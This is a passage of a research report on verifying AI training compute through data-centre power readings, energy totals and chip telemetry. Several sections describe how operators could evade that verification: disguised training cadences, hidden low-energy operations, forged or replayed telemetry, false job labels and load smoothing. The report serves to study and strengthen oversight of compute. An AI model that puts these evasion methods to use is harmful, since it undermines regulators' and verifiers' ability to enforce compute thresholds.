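A faster meter also reduces the risk of mistaking a fast oscillation for a slow one. In October 2024, the Texas grid operator recorded an oscillation from a cryptocurrency mine with a phasor measurement unit that reported 30 times a second. The oscillation appeared to be 25 MW at 7.5 Hz, but a faster recorder at the same place showed that it was about 50 MW at about 23 Hz.

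### Operators who try to hide

Kimpson and colleagues then assumed that the operator knew the tracker, its threshold and the meter's specifications. They simulated eight ways of disguising the cadence, at 46 settings in total. The tracker detected at least 95% of windows in 43 of these settings. The fixed-frequency tests did much worse, missing a large share of windows under seven of the eight disguises.

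One family of disguises worked against the tracker by making the amount of work in each training step highly irregular, so the steps had no common length. The chips stay as busy as before, but the model learns less from each token because some weight updates use far more text than is efficient.

Kimpson and colleagues measured how much extra computation the disguise requires by training a small language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens. One version of the disguise hid 55% of windows and required 267% more computation to reach the same loss. The other hid 73% of windows and required only 93% more computation, or 81% more when they adjusted the training settings to suit the disguise.

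If the example run also needed 93% more computation, it would take about 174 days instead of 90, or require 38,600 chips instead of 20,000. Its total would rise from 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP to 1.2 × 10^26, above the thresholds in California and New York.

The overhead could be lower for a frontier model. It depends on how much text a run can use in each update before learning becomes inefficient, which varies between runs. Kimpson and colleagues used a formula to estimate the first version's overhead under different assumptions and got 53 to 184%, with the lowest figure for runs that tolerate the largest updates. But the formula predicted 163% for the small model, well below the measured 267%, so it may also underestimate the overhead elsewhere. Only larger training experiments could show the overhead for a frontier model.

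In the test of a weaker disguise, where training makes up a smaller share of the site's load, the tracker detected every window even when the main run used only 20% of the computing power. However, other training and fine-tuning jobs used the remaining 80%, and their lines could have set off the tracker. The result therefore does not show whether it would find a small run at a site that mostly serves customers. In a separate test, Kimpson and colleagues used classifiers that combined the tracker's score with other features, and these detected every run that made up half of the load alongside unrelated work.

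### Watching for a whole day

A large training run lasts for weeks, so the verifier has many chances to detect it, but each check can also raise a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, a site that only served customers would set off about three alarms a day.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the evidence from successive windows. They compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated inference windows and calculate p, which is roughly the share that scored at least as high. The window then contributes a factor of

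1 / (2√p),

and the verifier declares training when the product of all the factors exceeds 1,000. A window with an average score (p = 0.5) has a factor of 0.71, so it weakens the case. If the first two windows both score higher than all 5,000 comparison windows, they are enough to raise the alarm.

With this rule, the chance of a false alarm stays at about 0.1% per site however long the verifier watches, if the simulated inference resembles the real site's load and the windows are independent. In 2,000 simulated days of inference, the rule raised three false alarms.

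Kimpson and colleagues applied the rule to 200 simulated runs that used the more effective disguise. It flagged 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. It flagged every run with the less effective disguise within six hours.

For nearly all of the remaining 13% of runs, the product does not grow on average, so the rule would not flag them even after months. A variant of the tracker that adds up the evidence from all possible paths, instead of using only the best one, raised the detection rate for this disguise only from 28% to 36% of windows, so most of the disguise's success does not come from how the tracker chooses its path. However, the simulation kept the average cadence the same all day. In a run lasting several weeks, a developer might change the settings or replace servers, and the new cadence could be easier to detect.

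### Other loads with a regular cycle

The tracker detects a regular schedule, and training is not the only work that has one. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that imitate the cycle without training a model:

- a program that carries out every part of a training step but throws away the update to the weights
- a program that calculates gradients but never uses them
- a non-AI program that repeats a heavy calculation at a similar pace
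- a power controller that switches back and forth between two levels
- an inference service whose requests arrive in regular bursts

The classifiers that combined the tracker's score with other features labelled at least 97% of the windows from each load as training. The first load, a program that discards its updates, draws the same power at the same moments as real training, so no method that uses only power readings can tell the two apart. An operator hiding a training run has no reason to run such a program. The other loads matter more, because they could lead a verifier to accuse an operator who has followed the rules.

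Real inference can also be periodic. Some operators process prompts on a separate group of servers, and a developer who evaluates a model on a large set of questions may run the same operations in batches of equal size. Kimpson and colleagues expect such work could produce a cycle like training's, but did not test recordings of it.

Equipment can also produce a line. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured a component between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz from the chip's own power management. This should matter less at a large site, because the controllers on different chips are not synchronised. The combined line from 20,000 independent controllers would be about 140 times as strong as the line from one controller, while a training line synchronised across 20,000 chips would be 20,000 times as strong as the line from one chip.

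Larger equipment can be more misleading. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) describes a 14.7 to 14.8 Hz oscillation that came from an area with many data centres and lasted about two hours. The owner of one facility traced it to the backup power units. The oscillation is far above the search band, but a meter that took two instantaneous readings a second would show it as a line near 0.7 Hz, in the middle of the range for training. A faster meter with a good filter would avoid this error.

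If the meter is on the grid rather than at the site, it may also pick up other customers' power use. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) notes that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, named AI training and the electric arc furnaces used to melt steel as the loads most likely to cause this type of oscillation.

A verifier could keep a list of known lines for each site, as physicists do for the instruments that search for gravitational waves. To compile it, the verifier would need access to the site's equipment. An operator who knew the list could also adjust a training run so that its line matched one on the list. A verifier should therefore treat a detection as a reason to inspect the site rather than proof of a violation.

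Some sites may also be allowed to do small amounts of training. The tracker would find the lines from this training too, and it cannot measure how large a run is, since that requires an estimate of how much work was done.

### Comparing the simulation with real sites

All the detection rates come from simulated power readings. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), a study of electricity grid stability. In this model, the cadence is between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz, the chips calculate for 55 to 80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% while they exchange results. Ko and Zhu based these values on published studies of chips and grid disturbances, because no measurements from the newest data centres were public.

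The drop in power assumed in the simulation looks conservative. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, 2025) reports readings from a large production run on H100 servers, in which power fell from close to the chips' maximum to near idle. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) describes a real training load that alternated between 50 and 100% of its rated power once a second. If swings this large reach the building's meter, a training run would be easier to detect than in the simulation.

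The assumed cadence is less realistic, because many real runs could be slower than 0.3 Hz, where the tracker's search band begins. Choukse and colleagues report swings that repeat anywhere from once a second or faster to once every tens of seconds, depending on job size. Krajacic and colleagues give a range of 0.05 to 1 Hz, and Chatterjee and colleagues give 0.1 to 1 Hz. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* assumes steps of one to ten seconds, which is also 0.1 to 1 Hz. The 70-billion-parameter model on 512 chips in the earlier example takes about eight seconds per step, or 0.125 Hz.

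Kimpson and colleagues argue that an operator who deliberately slowed the cadence would have to use larger updates, which would make learning less efficient. But an operator whose run already has long steps would lose no efficiency. To detect such a run, the verifier would have to search lower frequencies, which requires longer frames. A five-minute window would contain only eight frames of 64 seconds, for example, so the verifier would also need longer windows. Longer windows should be acceptable for a run that lasts 90 days, but nobody has measured the detection rate for such slow cycles.

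The best public record from outside a data centre suggests that slow cycles are common. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, examined about a year of readings from phasor measurement units near a 100 MW data centre on the grid of Dominion Energy, a US utility. They noticed the cycle because the power on one line was swinging by 10 to 15 MW after another line went out of service. Engineers first suspected that the grid had become unstable, but the longer record showed that the data centre's load had followed the same cycle before the outage.

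The cycle's frequency was 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024 and 0.4 Hz a year later, but most often it was 0.2 Hz, below the tracker's band. Each pattern lasted at least several days. The frequency sometimes drifted continuously and sometimes stayed constant, which supports using a method that can follow a changing frequency.

A slow cycle with sharp edges also produces weaker lines at multiples of its frequency. If the load spends equal time at high and low power, a 0.2 Hz cycle has a second line at 0.6 Hz with a third of the amplitude. The tracker might detect that line instead, although Kimpson and colleagues did not test this.

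The record from Mishra and colleagues shows that a utility can detect a data centre's regular cycle from outside the building. They did not confirm that the data centre was training AI models, so the record cannot be used to calculate how often the tracker would be right.

The model of inference has weaker support than the model of training. Ko and Zhu did not provide one, so Kimpson and colleagues wrote their own from descriptions of how serving systems work and chose the size of the fluctuations themselves. They deliberately made inference noisy, with more power in the search band than training has. This makes the test harder, but the false-alarm rate still applies only to sites that resemble their model. Their simulation left out reinforcement learning.

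Kimpson and colleagues could not check the model on their equipment. On a single A100, the training cycle changed power draw by only about 0.4%, or a few watts out of 370. A chip working alone never has to wait for others, so it lacks the low-power phase that makes the cycle visible at a large site.

Participants at a meeting of NASPI (2026), a forum for engineers who work with phasor measurements, said that very few load profiles from actual data centres were public. Cheerla reviewed 160 documents on how data centres behave on the grid and found that almost all the simulation studies of load swings used synthetic profiles or profiles derived from chip readings.

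Grid operators also have reasons to collect such data. The Texas operator has proposed that large loads not repeatedly change by more than 10 MW within five seconds, a limit the example cluster's 13 MW swing would exceed. Enforcing the rule would require fast meters at the sites. It would also lead some site operators to smooth their load, which could weaken the line that the tracker uses.

A measurement at a real site with many chips would settle whether the method works. Kimpson and colleagues plan one but do not yet have the hardware. They would need simultaneous readings from the building's meter and the chips to find out how much of the cycle reaches the meter through the power supplies and other equipment in between. They would also need a trustworthy record of the jobs, covering training with long and short steps, reinforcement learning, and months of ordinary inference. Utilities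 such as Dominion already have power readings for some sites, so if a data-centre operator shared its job records for the same dates, a first test could be possible without new equipment.

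## How much computation can an energy total leave unexplained?

A building's power meter may reveal that a site is training a model, but most laws on frontier AI depend on how many operations the training took. Every operation uses energy, so undeclared work should raise the electricity total above what the declared work needs. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculate how much work an operator could hide before a verifier noticed the extra energy use. They use only the energy total, not how power varies over time, so their method does not distinguish training from other work.

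They assume that the operator cannot tamper with the meter and that the declared work ran, though a power meter cannot confirm that it did. The operator controls everything else, including the number format, the values in the matrices, the clock speed and what the chip does when idle. The count covers hardware operations, and an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one.

Enskat and Wiesner could predict power accurately because they knew the chip, number format and batch size. A dishonest operator can choose these conditions to suit itself and misreport them.

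### The energy cost of one operation

Kimpson and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplication on an A100 in 60 versions, combining five number formats, two locations for the data and six patterns of values. Each matrix had 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, so every version took about 17 billion operations. The researchers divided the chip's reported energy by the number of operations.

The cheapest version multiplied 8-bit zeros and used 0.786 picojoules (pJ) per operation. The most expensive used 32-bit numbers and took 19.5 pJ. One kilowatt-hour would therefore pay for 4.6 × 10^18 operations of the cheapest kind but only 1.8 × 10^17 of the most expensive. Four factors determine the cost:

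| Factor | Ratio of highest to lowest cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 | Measured |
| Values multiplied | 1.88 | Measured |
| Location of the data | 1.04 | Measured |
| Supply voltage | About 1.5 | Assumed |

The three measured ratios multiply to 26.5. The version that used the most energy actually used 24.8 times as much as the one that used the least, so the factors are nearly independent.

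The number format matters most because shorter numbers need less circuitry. The 32-bit version also ran on the chip's general arithmetic units, since an A100's tensor cores do not handle full 32-bit numbers.

Multiplying zeros uses little energy because none of the input bits change. The pattern designed to use the most energy alternates between 0101… and 1010…, so every input bit flips at every step. Random numbers, which resemble the data in a real model, use almost as much energy as this pattern.

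Other experiments also found that data values have a large effect on power. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues found that an A100's power varied by up to 67% when they changed only the matrix values. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the values that drew more power also slowed the chip by about 4%, so they used about 1.74 times as much energy per operation. The same paper cites a 2024 study by Gregersen and colleagues, who found differences of almost 40% on an A100 and repeated some of their tests on an H100 and two other GPU types.

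The location of the data made little difference in the A100 experiment because a large matrix multiplication performs many operations on each byte it fetches. Kimpson and colleagues expect a much wider range for work limited by memory speed. Even among matrix multiplications, the effect can be larger than 4%. *EnergAIzer* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares two that took about the same time but drew 197 and 236 watts, because one made better use of the chip's cache. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) attributes 17.9% of the energy of an 8-bit multiplication on a B200 to moving data. Rewriting the program to move less data reduced the total energy by 5.5%.

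The voltage ratio is an estimate because Kimpson and colleagues could not set the clock speed on their computing platform, where it stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 megahertz. Chips run at about one volt and can typically vary this by 10% in either direction, which changes the energy per operation by a factor of up to (1.1/0.9)², or about 1.5. Liu and colleagues found that voltage changes little at low clock speeds but rises steeply near the maximum. An operator would therefore save the most energy per operation by slowing a chip running close to its top speed.

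### An energy limit and a capacity limit

β measures hidden work as the largest number of undeclared operations consistent with the energy total. Kimpson and colleagues express it as a share of the operations the chip could have performed over the same period at its peak rate for the declared number format. In their main example, they assume the verifier has confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit numbers.

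A 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ in the experiment, depending mostly on the values. An operator could do the declared work at 1.10 pJ per operation, and the verifier would have to accept an energy total based on 2.19 pJ. The operator could use the difference to run hidden 8-bit operations, which take as little as 0.51 pJ each.

Variation in overhead, the power a chip draws apart from its arithmetic, can similarly conceal work. Overhead can vary by 41.2 watts, so an operator that keeps it low can use up to that much power for hidden work.

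If the declared work uses a share h of the chip's 16-bit capacity, the energy limit on hidden work is

s × h + b,

where

s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14

and

b = 41.2 W / (0.51 pJ × 312 × 10^12 operations per second) ≈ 0.26.

Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The capacity limit is therefore

γ × (1 − h),

where γ is the peak speed of the hidden format divided by that of the declared one. For 8-bit work hidden behind 16-bit work on an A100, γ is 624/312 = 2.

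At any given h, β is the smaller of the two limits. More declared work provides more cover in the energy bill but leaves less free time, so an operator can hide the most where the limits are equal:

h = (γ − b) / (s + γ) ≈ 0.42

β = γ × (s + b) / (s + γ) ≈ 2 × 2.40 / 4.14 ≈ 1.16.

Adding up the watts gives the same result. At 42% of its capacity, the chip performs 131 trillion declared operations per second. At that rate, the uncertainty of 1.09 pJ per operation amounts to 143 watts, and the overhead adds 41 watts. Those 184 watts could power about 361 trillion hidden operations per second at 0.51 pJ each, which is 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit peak of 312 trillion.

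β can be greater than one because it measures hidden 8-bit work against the chip's 16-bit capacity. The declared work leaves 58% of the time free, and in that time the chip can do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. If the hidden work also used 16-bit numbers, each operation would cost at least 0.76 pJ, γ would be 1, and β would fall to 0.66.

### Measuring the overhead and the price of hidden work

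Kimpson and colleagues found the range of the overhead by measuring the chip in five idle conditions, from a cold chip with no program loaded to a chip that had just finished heavy work. The readings ran from 62.9 to 96.2 watts. The researchers widened this range by 5% at each end to allow for sensor error, which gives the width of 41.2 watts.

The energy attributed to a hidden operation must exclude power that the chip would have drawn anyway. The experiment compared ten-second periods that all began with the same declared 16-bit work, which kept the chip busy for 30% of the time. Different amounts of hidden work followed, and the chip was idle for the remainder. Total energy rose linearly, by 0.53 pJ for each additional 8-bit operation. The calculation uses 0.51 pJ, the lower end of the statistical uncertainty, to avoid underestimating how much computation an operator could hide.

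Dividing total energy by total operations, as in the first experiment, would have given about 0.79 pJ per operation. That figure includes a share of the baseline power, which the chip draws whether or not a cheating operator adds hidden work.

### Matching the energy of honest and dishonest runs

The figure of 1.16 is an upper limit that combines the least energy-intensive declared work, the lowest overhead and the least energy-intensive hidden work. A real chip may be unable to reach all three at once. Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of runs on another A100 to find out how much an operator could hide in practice.

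In each pair, the honest run did its declared 16-bit work with values that take more energy to process, then stayed idle until ten seconds had passed. The dishonest run did the same number of declared operations with values that take less energy to process and used the energy it saved for hidden 8-bit work. The verifier's test accepted a run if its energy was no more than three standard deviations above the average of the honest runs.

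| Share of capacity used by declared work | Hidden work that passed the test |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 0.216 | 0.41 |

In every case, the chip did almost twice as much hidden work as declared work. For the last row, the formula allows hidden work of up to 0.72. The dishonest run fell short of that partly because the honest run used only 1.84 pJ per operation instead of 2.19, which left less energy for hidden work. Time also limited the hidden work, because real programs do not reach the chip's published peak speed. Above a declared share of about 0.24, the dishonest run did not fit into ten seconds.

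The largest amount an operator can hide on the A100 under these conditions is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16. The hidden operations in the matched runs used about 0.54 pJ each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros. The test proves that an operator can hide that many operations within an energy total, but not that an operator could hide the same amount of useful training.

### What a verifier gains from further knowledge

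A verifier would normally know more than the energy total and the declared format. Kimpson and colleagues calculate how far β would fall as the verifier gained information or could rule out some kinds of hidden work. Each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work used the declared format | 1.16 | Costs measured, format check assumed |
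| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again | 0.34 | Remaining error and known clock speed assumed |
| Hidden work resembles the layers of a real model | 0.071 | Cost measured on two examples, restriction assumed |
| The chip was never cold during the period | 0.059 | Overhead measured, restriction assumed |

By running the declared work again, the verifier would learn how much energy that work uses with its actual values, though its chips may need slightly more or less energy than the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assume a remaining error of 0.05 pJ per operation. When they repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2 to 3%, which would put β between 0.29 and 0.32. They have not compared different chip models. If the error between chips from different manufacturers were 0.2 pJ, β would be about 0.54.

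This step works only if the verifier knows the clock speed, and therefore the voltage, at which the operator's chip ran. Without that information, the declared work could have used up to 1.5 times more or less energy than in the verifier's test, and β would stay at about 1. The chip reports its clock speed, but through software that the operator controls. The chip could instead sign its readings, the site could lock all clocks to one speed, or an antenna could pick up the frequency from outside. Verifiers can't yet use any of these methods, so every figure below 1.16 in the table remains conditional on knowing the clock speed.

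The amount of computation that could be hidden falls most, proportionally, when multiplying zeros is ruled out. The figure of 0.51 pJ per operation applies to that work, which would not help train a model. Kimpson and colleagues therefore measured one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, after converting most of its arithmetic to 8-bit integers. With real text as input, each additional operation used 2.54 or 3.21 pJ, depending on the shape of the input. At 2.54 pJ, the same spare energy could power only a fifth as many hidden operations.

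The researchers do not claim that all useful computation uses this much energy, and there are reasons to think that some uses less. In their first experiment, no 16-bit multiplication used more than 2.19 pJ per operation, even with the most energy-intensive values. Large multiplications like these make up most of the computation in training. The Pythia test also measured only a layer processing text, without the backward pass or the optimiser update. The figure of 0.071 therefore shows how strongly β depends on the energy per operation of hidden work, but a verifier could not rely on it as a limit for hidden training.

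The last step excludes the lowest overhead readings, because a chip working throughout the period cannot be cold. This narrows the overhead's range from 41.2 watts to 31.3 watts. About 70% of the remaining β of 0.059 comes from the overhead. If a trusted device at the site reported the overhead directly, only the sensor's error would remain and β would fall to about 0.03.

Kimpson and colleagues also consider a verifier who assumes that any hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, on the grounds that nobody would train a frontier model with 8-bit integers. This gives the 0.66 mentioned above, or 0.23 if the verifier also reruns the declared work. The assumption is reasonable for an A100 but less so for newer chips, which have an 8-bit floating-point format that developers use for training.

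### One chip model and its built-in sensor

All the measurements come from the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Newer chips support shorter number formats, so γ can be larger. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) reports that Nvidia's Blackwell generation performs 1,926 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 7,700 trillion with 4-bit numbers, a ratio of 4. With that ratio and the A100's other values, β would be about 1.56. Hidden operations could also use less energy. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) reports that a smaller Blackwell chip drew about 17 watts for 4-bit arithmetic and 46 for 8-bit.

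The A100 figure may be too low for an operator that can change the clock speed. Because the clock speed hardly changed during the experiments, the range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ leaves out most of the effect of voltage. If a lower voltage reduced both the lowest energy per operation for declared work and the energy per operation for hidden work by a third, the formula would give a β of about 1.5. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the clock would widen the range, but they lacked the measurements to say by how much.

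The researchers also read the energy from the chip's own counter, although the method requires a separate meter. The counter has no published accuracy figure, so they used the 5% tolerance documented for much older chips. A meter on the supply cable would have its own error. It would also register cooling and losses in the power supply, which would make the overhead less certain and increase β. Kimpson's experiment with a current probe on an H200 does not provide the missing measurement, because the probe cannot measure total energy.

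The formula covers a single chip. In a cluster, an operator could give some chips more declared work than others, or run different formats on different chips, and each chip would have its own energy and capacity limits. Kimpson and colleagues leave the calculation for several chips open. Multiplying 1.16 by the capacity of a data centre would therefore not give a valid estimate of how much work an operator could hide there.

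A detailed record of power over time could reduce the uncertainty. In the formula, the operator can freely change the energy used per operation from moment to moment, so only the total matters. But real chips take time to change their clock speed and power, and an operator may have declared a schedule in advance. A verifier could use these constraints to rule out some combinations of declared and hidden work, but nobody has calculated how many.

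### Consequences for a FLOP threshold

The results for one chip already suggest that energy is too imprecise for checking a declared total close to a threshold. In the matched runs, the energy test missed hidden work equal to about 190% of the declared work, more than six times the European Commission's 30% error margin. If the verifier could also rerun the declared work at the right clock speed, the test could still miss hidden work equal to about 41% of the declared work. This figure falls below 30% only in the last two rows of the table, where it is about 7% and 6%. These percentages apply to a chip that is busy with declared work nearly all the time. They are higher for a chip with little declared work, because the uncertainty in the overhead stays the same.

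An energy total can also set a ceiling on the number of operations without any declaration, but the ceiling is of little use on a busy chip. If an A100 draws its full 400 watts, the power left after subtracting the lowest possible overhead is enough for about 670 trillion of the least energy-intensive operations per second. That is more than the chip's 8-bit peak of 624 trillion, so the verifier learns nothing beyond what the chip's specifications already show. At an average of 200 watts, the ceiling is 275 trillion, less than half the peak. Low readings are therefore more informative than high ones, and a meter is better for confirming that chips were mostly idle than for measuring how much computation they did.

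Energy records may still help catch large errors in developers' reports. The AI Act requires providers to document the known or estimated energy consumption of their models. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues suggest that regulators use energy consumption to estimate how long the hardware ran. Regulators could then use that time to estimate FLOP and compare the result with the provider's own figures.

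Erben and colleagues would treat a discrepancy of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation, because honest estimates by different methods can differ by a factor of two. They warn that such comparisons would not detect fraudulent reports, because the provider supplies all the figures. The regulator would also need to know the number format, which on the A100 can alone change the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5.

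## Can readings be trusted when the operator controls the equipment?

Most experiments on detecting hidden training assume that the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator cannot forge what the chip reports, and Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier owns a meter the operator cannot tamper with. But in a real data centre, the operator owns most of the instruments.

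### Who controls each instrument

Rahman and Tajdari consider two kinds of evader. A cloud customer controls its own programs but not the operating system or hardware underneath them, so the provider can normally read the chips without the customer's help. A company or state with its own data centre controls all the software and can also open the servers. In that case, the sources of evidence run from least to most independent:

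| Source | Who controls it | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Job records | Operator | The scheduler, its administrators and what users typed |
| Chip telemetry | Operator, unless the chip protects it | The driver, the host computer and the firmware |
| Flow records | Operator | The switches and the server that collects their data |
| Network tap | Verifier, or both sides jointly | The tap's seal, and that no traffic bypasses it |
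| Power meter | Verifier | The meter's seal, and that no supply bypasses it |

Chips are normally designed with controls over telemetry. Nvidia's *Manage Performance Counters Reference* describes a setting that lets a computer's administrator decide who may read the performance counters. By default, only administrators can read them.

Ansari recommends hardware that reveals tampering, the standard that nuclear inspectors use, because absolute protection against a state is unrealistic. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

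The operator also has to trust the verifier not to use its devices to steal secrets. Features built into the chip give the most detailed view of how it is used, but a state may suspect that a foreign supplier has tampered with them.

### False and replayed readings

An operator with full control of the software can replace any reading the chip reports about itself, including operation counts, memory use and power, with invented numbers or with readings recorded during permitted work. This takes almost no computing time. An instrument outside the operator's control would still register the real activity.

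Suppose the telemetry falsely shows half of the example cluster's 20,000 H100s idle when all are training. An idle H100 draws about 600 watts less than a busy one, so if the telemetry were true, the site would draw about 25 MW instead of 31 MW. A sealed meter would show the extra 6 MW. If the false readings hide only the type of work, the total draw may still look right, because a busy inference service can use as much power as training. The verifier would then need other evidence, such as a network tap.

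Rahman and Tajdari list three requirements for telemetry that a verifier can trust:

- **A protected read path.** The monitoring program must get its numbers from a part of the chip that the operator's software cannot alter.
- **Signed and fresh messages.** The chip signs each reading, and the verifier can send a random number that the chip must include in its reply, so an old recording will not pass.
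- **Verified monitoring software.** The chip or host must prove which program is running. Otherwise the operator could install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

These measures protect a reading only after the sensor has produced it. The power sensor is on the circuit board, outside the chip, so someone could alter it and the signed message could then contain a false value. O'Gara and colleagues say that protection against physical tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, is an open problem.

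### What current chips protect

Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already have some of the necessary parts. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes secure boot, in which the chip checks its firmware at start-up and runs only code that Nvidia has signed. Each H100 also has its own private key, which Nvidia burns into the chip during manufacture. The chip can use this key to produce an attestation report, a signed description of its state that a user can check before sending the chip any work. The report proves that the chip is genuine and runs the right firmware, but it does not record what the chip has computed.

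The chips also offer Confidential Computing, which protects a customer's data and code from whoever owns the machine. It encrypts messages between the chip and its host, and both ends count them, so the chip rejects any message that an attacker records and resends. The same technique could stop an operator from passing off old telemetry as current.

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the protection is meant to cover basic physical attacks, such as a device that listens in on the connection to the host, but not sophisticated ones. This matters for verification because a state that owns both the chips and the building has the time and access to attempt the sophisticated ones.

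### Confidential mode turns off performance counters

Privacy and observability conflict on Nvidia's H100. According to Nvidia's documentation, the chip disables all its performance counters in full confidential mode, because an attacker could use them to work out what it is doing. That probably removes the tensor and memory activity readings that a verifier would use to estimate how many operations the chip performed, since Nvidia's monitoring software takes both from hardware counters.

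A development mode leaves the counters on but switches off some of the protections. According to Nvidia's release notes (2025), a chip started in this mode fails attestation, so a verifier cannot get both the counters and a valid attestation report. Nvidia's *Known Issues* for its kernel profiler is stricter and rules out profiling in any confidential mode.

Confidential mode could deprive a cloud provider of the telemetry it needs to classify its customers' work. The driver that supplies simpler readings, such as power and temperature, runs inside the customer's protected virtual machine, and the server's management controller receives only anonymous data about the card's health. The documentation does not state, however, that confidential mode blocks these readings.

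The monitoring program could run inside the protected machine and send out only its conclusion. Alternatively, the chip could sign coarse totals, such as the number of operations per day, which would reveal much less than detailed counters. Either option would need new software, and signed totals would also need Nvidia's cooperation.

Confidential mode is also poorly suited to large training runs. According to the 2025 release notes, it does not support a feature, common in large clusters, that lets network cards read a chip's memory directly. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI in confidential mode, measured an 18 to 32% loss of training throughput on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. With that loss, the 90-day example run would take 110 to 132 days. For inference, Nvidia reports minimal overhead on a newer chip.

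### False labels and reshaped work

Even when telemetry is signed, an operator can give a job a false name at no cost, which corrupts the record of the job's type and purpose. Splitting a run across several accounts also hides which chips belong to the same cluster. Telemetry or a power meter may show that a job labeled "inference" is actually training. Neither can show that a job labeled as customer service is generating answers for reinforcement learning, but network traffic might, if it carries frequent new weights.

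An operator can also disguise the workload without tampering with the instruments, as researchers have done in tests against classifiers and power meters. All the readings are then accurate, but the patterns a verifier uses to infer the type of workload are misleading. The totals are more reliable, because a disguised run still has to carry out its operations and use energy and chip-hours to do so.

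Kimpson and colleagues point out that every such change reduces throughput, learning efficiency or both, so a disguised run needs more chip-hours than an open one.

### Power smoothing that protects the grid

Many operators flatten their electrical load for innocent reasons, such as avoiding grid disturbances. Choukse and colleagues found that the power swings of a large training run were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 Hz, close to frequencies at which parts of the grid naturally oscillate. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida, whose output swung by about 200 MW, caused a grid oscillation that stopped only when the plant went offline. Choukse and colleagues warn that the power swings of large training jobs could exceed 200 MW.

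Utilities may therefore limit how much a load varies at critical frequencies, for example between 0.1 and 20 Hz. This range includes the whole band where Kimpson and colleagues look for signs of training. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) reports that guidance from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation lists software, chip-level smoothing and energy storage in racks as ways to reduce the swings.

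The software method gives chips filler calculations to do whenever their real work pauses. Choukse and colleagues' version slowed training by less than 5%. Ardestani and colleagues describe one at Meta that runs all the time and backs off when training needs the arithmetic units. It can draw nearly 800 watts per GB200 and slows training by less than 3%. It completely removed the training pulses from a large cluster's load. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* presents a similar tool. SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* estimates that the wasted energy costs a gigawatt site tens of millions of dollars a year. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) describes such software as only a supplement to other measures.

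Filler also distorts other readings. Meta's version runs on the tensor cores, so a counter of hardware operations would include it, and it adds to the energy total. A dishonest operator could declare filler while running hidden work instead. However, Meta's filler uses no data from the chip's main memory, so a verifier with trustworthy counters could recognise it by its heavy arithmetic and lack of memory traffic.

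Energy storage flattens the load without extra calculations. Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes racks with capacitors that charge when the chips draw little power and discharge when they draw a lot. In a test during language model training, the rack's peak demand on the grid fell by 30%, and the capacitors "largely eliminated" the variations. The power supply in *EasyRider* uses a battery to spread sudden changes over 30 seconds or more, and Nvidia's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* describes a system that combines capacitors with batteries.

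Nvidia's capacitors hold 65 joules per chip. To flatten a regular cycle completely, the storage must hold at least

E = ΔP × ρ × (1 − ρ) × T,

where ΔP is the drop in power, ρ the share of the cycle spent computing and T the length of the cycle. Take a 1,100-watt chip that computes for 0.7 seconds and then draws 30% less power for 0.3 seconds. The storage needs 330 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 1 ≈ 69 joules, just above what the capacitors hold. If the power dropped by 1,000 watts, it would need 210 joules, and an eight-second step with the 30% drop would need about 550. The capacitors alone could therefore nearly erase the cycle in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, but much of a deeper or slower one would remain.

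To hide the example run's 13 MW swing, an operator would need to store only about 0.8 kilowatt-hours for the same one-second cycle, and the training would not slow down. Kimpson and colleagues expect the costs to come from power electronics large enough to handle the swing, energy losses and wear. Over 90 days, the equipment would charge and discharge about 7.8 million times.

### A meter on the chip side of the storage

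The verifier can respond by installing a meter between the storage and the chips, where the load still rises and falls. Kimpson and colleagues add that a meter on the storage itself would also work, because the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the training.

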